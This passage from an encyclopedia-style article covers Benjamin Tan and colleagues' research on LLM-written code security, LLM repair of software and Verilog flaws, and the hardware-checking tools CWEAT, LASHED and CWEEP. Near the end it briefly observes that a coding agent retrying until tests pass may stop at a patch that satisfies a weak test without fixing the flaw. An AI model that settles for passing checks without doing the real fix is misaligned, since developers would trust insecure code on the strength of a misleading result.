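Xu and colleagues also used a benchmark that addresses one of the gaps in the Copilot study by requiring programs to work as well as be secure. Their method raised the average pass rate from 49.7% to 69.6%, so about three in ten programs still failed even when the relevant risks were named.

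These results do not apply directly to coding agents, which can run programs, use security tools and correct their own work. Xu and colleagues gave their models no such feedback. In the closest comparison, each model reviewed and repaired its own first draft, and the rate of safe code reached only 54.9%. An agent that also runs CodeQL or security tests might do considerably better because it would not have to rely on its own judgment. The code would still be checked, but with less work for the developer.

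### Reception

The paper won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in the field. In 2023 it also won a prize from the journal *Cybersecurity* for the best paper on machine learning and security. Wired, New Scientist and The Register covered the first version in 2021. Dolan-Gavitt said in NYU Tandon's *AI can write code like humans* that the 40% was "a little bit higher" than he would have expected.

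Tan and Pearce presented the work in August 2022 at Black Hat, a large security conference attended mainly by practitioners. They recommended using Copilot together with static analysis, since checking everything by hand takes too long, and closed by advising that "Copilot should remain a Co-pilot". Security Boulevard's *Crappy code, crappy Copilot* (2022) highlighted their warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. Programmers using a forum such as Stack Overflow can see that other people wrote the answers and may have made mistakes, but they get no such reminder when a suggestion appears in their own editor.

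The magazine *Communications of the ACM* republished the study in February 2025 with Holz's commentary. The new version has no new data, so the 40% figure still dates from the original study. Pearce and colleagues wrote in the new version that every scenario had produced vulnerable code at least once, but their table shows that the web redirect scenario produced none.

### Tan's public remarks on AI

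Tan's University of Calgary profile lists his press appearances. The early ones, in The Register and New Scientist in 2021, were about Copilot. Later ones covered using ChatGPT to write malware (CyberScoop, 2022), other malicious uses of ChatGPT (CBC News, 2023) and protection against deepfake images in Alberta (CityNews, 2024).

In the profile, Tan asks "how do we trust AI 'enhanced' systems?" and, of LLMs, "are they robust and safe?" He says he wants to find out how LLMs can improve cybersecurity and what security risks come with using them. In hardware security, he thinks AI could help defenders detect malicious circuits but could also find new ways to attack. His remarks there concern the reliability and security of particular systems, and he does not discuss wider risks from AI.

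## Language models for repairing software and checking chip designs

Soon after the Copilot study, Tan began testing whether LLMs could make code more secure. In the zero-shot repair study, whose final version appeared in 2023, Pearce, Tan and colleagues used general-purpose models to repair security flaws that another tool had already found. Many earlier systems had learned repair from pairs of flawed and corrected code. These models had no such training, but they had been trained on a lot of public code, including comments in which programmers marked bugs and fixes.

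### How the repair experiment worked

A security tool first reports a flaw's type and location. A script turns the report and the nearby code into a prompt. In the more detailed prompts, the script keeps the flawed lines as a comment labelled "BUG" and adds the word "FIXED" where the new code should begin. The model writes the new code from there, and the script puts it back into the program.

The patched program then had to pass functional tests, which checked that it still did its job, and a security test, which checked that the flaw was gone. The Copilot study had no functional tests. For short programs in C and Python, the researchers ran CodeQL again as the security test. For real software, they used an input known to trigger the flaw and checked that it no longer did.

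One of the real flaws was in libtiff, a library for handling TIFF images. A loop in one of its tools read an image one plane at a time and stored each in the next slot of a fixed-size list. It ran once for each plane the image file specified, so a file that specified too many could make the tool write past the end of the list.

The source file has about 9,100 lines, far more than the models could take in, so the script included only some definitions and the part of the function leading up to the loop. One of OpenAI's Codex models then changed the loop's condition from `s < spp` to `s < spp && s < MAX_SAMPLES`, so the loop stops when the list is full. This is equivalent to the fix libtiff's developers had written.

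The developers' fix may have been in the model's training data, though. The researchers found it in the training data of a small model they had built for the study, but they could not inspect Codex's training data.

### Results on artificial and real flaws

| Flawed programs | Patches generated | Patches that passed | Share | Fixed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 written by Codex | 58,500 | 3,688 | 6.3% | Both types of flaw |
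| 7 written by hand | 10,000 | 2,796 | 28.0% | All 7 |
| 12 from real software | 19,600 | 982 | 5.0% | 8 |

The low rate for the 117 short programs comes mostly from one task, in which the program had to multiply two numbers and return the answer as text. The text could need 318 characters of memory, and the prompt included this number in CodeQL's message. Even so, only 2.2% of the patches that compiled both worked and were safe, compared with 29.6% for the other task, the SQL one from the Copilot study.

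Codex had done much better when it first wrote the SQL program, with 93.6% of its attempts working and safe. One possible reason is that the repair prompt included the flawed code, which may have made the model more likely to repeat it, much as an unsafe function elsewhere in the file had influenced Copilot.

Leaving out the flawed code caused other problems. In one hand-written program, only that code showed how a web page should look, so without it the models wrote safe pages that failed the functional tests. Across all seven programs, 40.2% of compiling patches passed when the models had no help, compared with 52.5% when they had both the old code and the error message.

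With real software, the models did best when the fix was short and in one place. They failed on two flaws that needed new code, on one where the developers had removed 10 lines and added 14, and on one that needed a small but subtle change to two nested loops.

### How many repairs were genuine

ExtractFix, a specialised tool that works out from a crash what condition a correct program must meet, repaired ten of the same 12 flaws. The models scored eight, but that score depends on the tests being right.

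For each flaw, Pearce and colleagues read the passing patch that each model was most confident in. They judged 24 of these 38 patches unreasonable. For two of the eight "repaired" flaws, none of the patches they read was reasonable, so six is the fairer number to compare with ExtractFix's ten. The models also convincingly fixed one flaw that ExtractFix could not.

A high pass rate did not guarantee good patches either. For one of those two flaws, one Codex model given one type of prompt produced 23 patches that compiled, and all of them passed both tests. The patch with the model's highest confidence score was still unreasonable, which suggests that the tests were too weak to separate good patches from bad ones.

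This problem is older than LLMs. Pearce and colleagues cite GenProg, an earlier repair program whose creators reported fixing 55 bugs. When other researchers tested the patches more strictly, only two were correct.

The researchers also looked up where the real developers had fixed each bug and asked the models to write their fix in the same place. A developer with a new bug report would have to find that place, which can be much of the work because a program often crashes far from the mistake that caused the crash.

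Pearce and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet "deliver real value" in a repair system. Their results support using a model to suggest patches, but show why someone should still read a patch that has passed its tests.

### Finding and fixing flaws in Verilog

The zero-shot study also included two short Verilog designs with security flaws, and Codex models fixed both at least once. The group used static analysis to look for flaws in whole chips. In *Don't CWEAT It*, Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial code checker on a chip design from Hack@DAC, a competition in finding hardware flaws. The checker gave 597 warnings, but only 19 came from the rules they had chosen as relevant to security.

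Their own tool, CWEAT, searches Verilog for patterns typical of five CWEs. One is a condition that lets a debug signal override a lock, so the tool looks for signal names containing "lock" but ignores "clock". CWEAT gave 53 warnings on the same chip. The researchers, five of whom worked at Intel, confirmed 11 as security concerns, rejected 33 and could not decide on nine.

The group then returned to repair in a 2023 preprint by Ahmad and colleagues, which used a larger set of ten Verilog flaws. Four came from MITRE's examples and three from the Hack@DAC chip, and the researchers planted the other three in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They generated 20,000 patches with four models, and 6,376 (31.9%) passed functional and security tests, including at least one for every flaw. The version published in an IEEE journal in 2024 covers 15 flaws.

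Results depended heavily on the model and the instructions. The best Codex model succeeded 47.4% of the time, while CodeGen, a smaller open model, succeeded 6.7% of the time. With the best settings for each flaw, nine of the ten flaws were fixed on every attempt. The researchers found those settings by trying them all, and a designer with a new flaw would need a way to test the results to do the same.

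Some of the instructions also gave away much of the answer. One told the model to "Assign 0 to register when reset is low", which a designer would know to write only after working out the fix. The hardest flaw to repair required the model to delete a line without replacing it.

The security test for the three Hack@DAC flaws was CWEAT itself. A patch passed if CWEAT no longer gave the same warning in the same place. The test was independent of the model that wrote the patches, but it was weak because CWEAT looks for patterns, and a patch could remove the pattern and leave the chip insecure.

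Ahmad and colleagues also tried their best model on 32 non-security bugs that other researchers had used to test CirFix, a conventional repair tool. The model fixed 17.5 with no description of the bug, counting one partial repair as half, and 20 with a short description. CirFix fixed 16, but it had to find each bug itself, while the model was given its location. CirFix did, however, use the circuit's correct outputs as a guide, which the model did not have.

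Ahmad and colleagues suggested that further training on Verilog might improve repairs. The group had already shown in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation* that CodeGen, after such training, could outperform Codex at writing working circuits. The group's prize-winning VeriGen paper appeared in an ACM journal in 2024.

### Which of the early limits still hold

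Language models can now repair many ordinary Verilog bugs without being told where they are. *Adding Context to LLM-Guided Verilog Repair*, presented at a chip-design conference in 2025, reports a repair rate of 65.6% for a model that was not given the location or the steps of the fix. Elnaggar's 2025 master's thesis at the University of Calgary, *Investigating Automatic Bug Repair Using Large Language Models for Digital Hardware Design*, reports that a model given feedback on its attempts repaired 26 of 32 bugs, compared with 23 for the best method without feedback. Both studies deal with bugs that make a circuit work incorrectly, which ordinary tests can reveal, whereas a security flaw may have no effect until someone attacks the chip.

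Models can also handle more text now. Those in the zero-shot study were limited to 4,096 tokens, including their own answer, and could change only one place in one file. A current coding agent can search a whole project, edit several files and run the tests. The zero-shot study is therefore weak evidence of how often today's systems can produce a good patch.

Its warning about tests still applies, and agents may make the problem worse. An agent that keeps trying until the tests pass will sometimes stop at a patch that satisfies a weak test without fixing the flaw. Xu and colleagues' 2026 test of self-repair showed that having the model review its own work is not enough either. Pearce and colleagues recommended stricter methods such as fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing can expose bad patches that a project's own tests miss, though it cannot prove that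 a patch is safe.

### LASHED: dividing the work between a model and static analysis

*FLAG* (2023), by Ahmad, Tan, Karri and Pearce, used a language model to identify suspicious lines of code, but had no static analysis tool to confirm them. *LASHED* (2025), by Ahmad, Pearce and colleagues, added one. Static analysis tools need as input the signals that matter for security, which a language model can often identify from the code. The tools can then check the model's suggestions.

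LASHED first uses a language model to read the Verilog and list the signals that matter for a particular CWE. A static analysis tool then checks the code around those signals. Finally, the model reviews the tool's warnings, discards those that seem harmless and explains the rest.

In the Hack@DAC chip, for example, a debug port was supposed to check a long password before giving access, but it used only the last 32 bits, which an attacker could find by trying every combination. The model found the signals that held the password, the static tool flagged the line that filled the remaining bits with zeros, and the model identified this as an access-control problem.

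For flaws involving locks and privileges, LASHED uses formal verification, which checks mathematically whether a rule always holds. The model supplies the signal names and conditions for a rule such as "this register must not change while it is locked". The verification tool then tries to prove the rule, and the model reviews any rule that fails. If the model gets the conditions wrong, the tool may report a failure unrelated to security.

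The researchers tested LASHED on four open-source chips and five CWEs, using two OpenAI models from 2024 and four versions of the prompt. In the best setup, the prompt gave the larger model, GPT-4o, an example of the flaw and asked it to reconsider its first answer. Of the 40 warnings from this setup, 35 (87.5%) were plausible weaknesses. Across all 160 runs, 277 of 545 warnings (51%) were plausible. The 277 include duplicates because the researchers checked the same chips repeatedly with different settings.

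Accuracy also varied with the type of flaw. All 45 warnings about debug access were plausible, but only 15 of the 53 warnings about changes to lock bits were, because the model kept mistaking other registers for locks. On one of the four chips, only 10% of warnings were plausible.

The 87.5% is the share of warnings that were right. It doesn't measure how many flaws LASHED missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in these chips. Across both models, the more careful prompt cut plausible warnings from 80 to 67 and false alarms from 103 to 41. That is probably a good trade for a designer who would otherwise ignore the tool, but a poor one for a final security review. The researchers themselves judged the warnings by reading the code, and they called the ones they accepted "plausible" because they had not shown that an attacker could exploit the flaws.

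### Checking hardware in 2026

Tan's newest tool for this problem uses static analysis instead of a language model. *CWEEP* (Kwan and Tan, 2026) returned to the approach of CWEAT and extended it from five CWEs to 14. Kwan and Tan chose static analysis because it is cheap and works on unfinished code. CWEEP scanned each of two competition chips in under three minutes on an ordinary computer. LASHED took about as long to look for a single CWE, at an average cost of 38 cents with GPT-4o, which would add up for a team that checks its code after every change.

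CWEEP gave 51 warnings on the 2021 Hack@DAC chip, and Kwan and Tan judged 31 (60.8%) of them correct. On the 2018 chip, 17 of 33 were correct. Kwan and Tan report that 17.5% of CWEAT's warnings on the 2021 chip were correct, although its published counts, 11 of 53, come to about 21%. Different people judged the two sets of warnings, and CWEEP searched for more types of flaw, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Kwan and Tan also reconstructed CWEAT themselves, which allows a fairer comparison. For flaws in the logic that moves a circuit from one state to another, their changes raised the share of correct warnings from 16.7% to 77.8%.

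CWEEP can also suggest repairs using fixed rules, and these need checking as much as a model's do. Kwan and Tan examined 51 suggestions for designs from an LLM-generated dataset, and 30 were wrong. In one case, CWEEP correctly found that a debug signal gave access to protected memory and removed that signal, but left a second debug signal in the same condition. Kwan and Tan say designers should still use their own judgment.

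LASHED and CWEEP both often make mistakes in deciding which signals matter for security. CWEEP relies on names, so it can mistake a harmless signal with "key" in its name for a secret. A language model has an advantage over name matching because it can use the rest of the code to infer what a signal does. Kwan and Tan consider static analysis unsuitable for finding leaks through physical side channels, such as power use, without knowledge of the design. In LASHED's tests, 21 of 23 warnings about such leaks were plausible. Tan co-wrote two papers in 2025 on automatically identifying security-relevant signals.

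Other groups are combining these methods. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (Knechtel, Sinanoglu and Karri, 2026) cites LASHED alongside MARVEL, in which several LLM agents look for flaws in RTL code. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) also uses several agents, which can look up relevant information.

Researchers lack good test material, so it is hard to say which approach is best. CWEAT, LASHED and CWEEP were all tested on the 2021 Hack@DAC chip. Kwan and Tan point out that MITRE often takes its example code from the same competitions, so a tool built from those examples may do better on competition chips than on an unfamiliar one. LASHED did nearly as well on OpenTitan, a much larger design, which is some evidence against such an advantage. *AttackonCTF* (2026) deals with the related problem of protecting hardware competition benchmarks now that LLMs are available.

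New flaws generated by an LLM can be repetitive. In parts of the dataset that Kwan and Tan examined, nearly all the examples were versions of the same bug. Tan, Pearce and three co-authors had worked on better tests in a 2024 workshop paper, *Toward Hardware Security Benchmarking of LLMs*. *HardSecBench* (2026), which cites that paper, tests whether models account for security when they write hardware code.

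*Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a literature review, also questions the use of CWEs as the standard, because CWE-based methods often lack the depth to deal with circuit-level vulnerabilities. It calls for evaluations that go beyond the CWE catalogue. This criticism applies to CWEAT, LASHED and CWEEP because all three search for weaknesses MITRE has already described.
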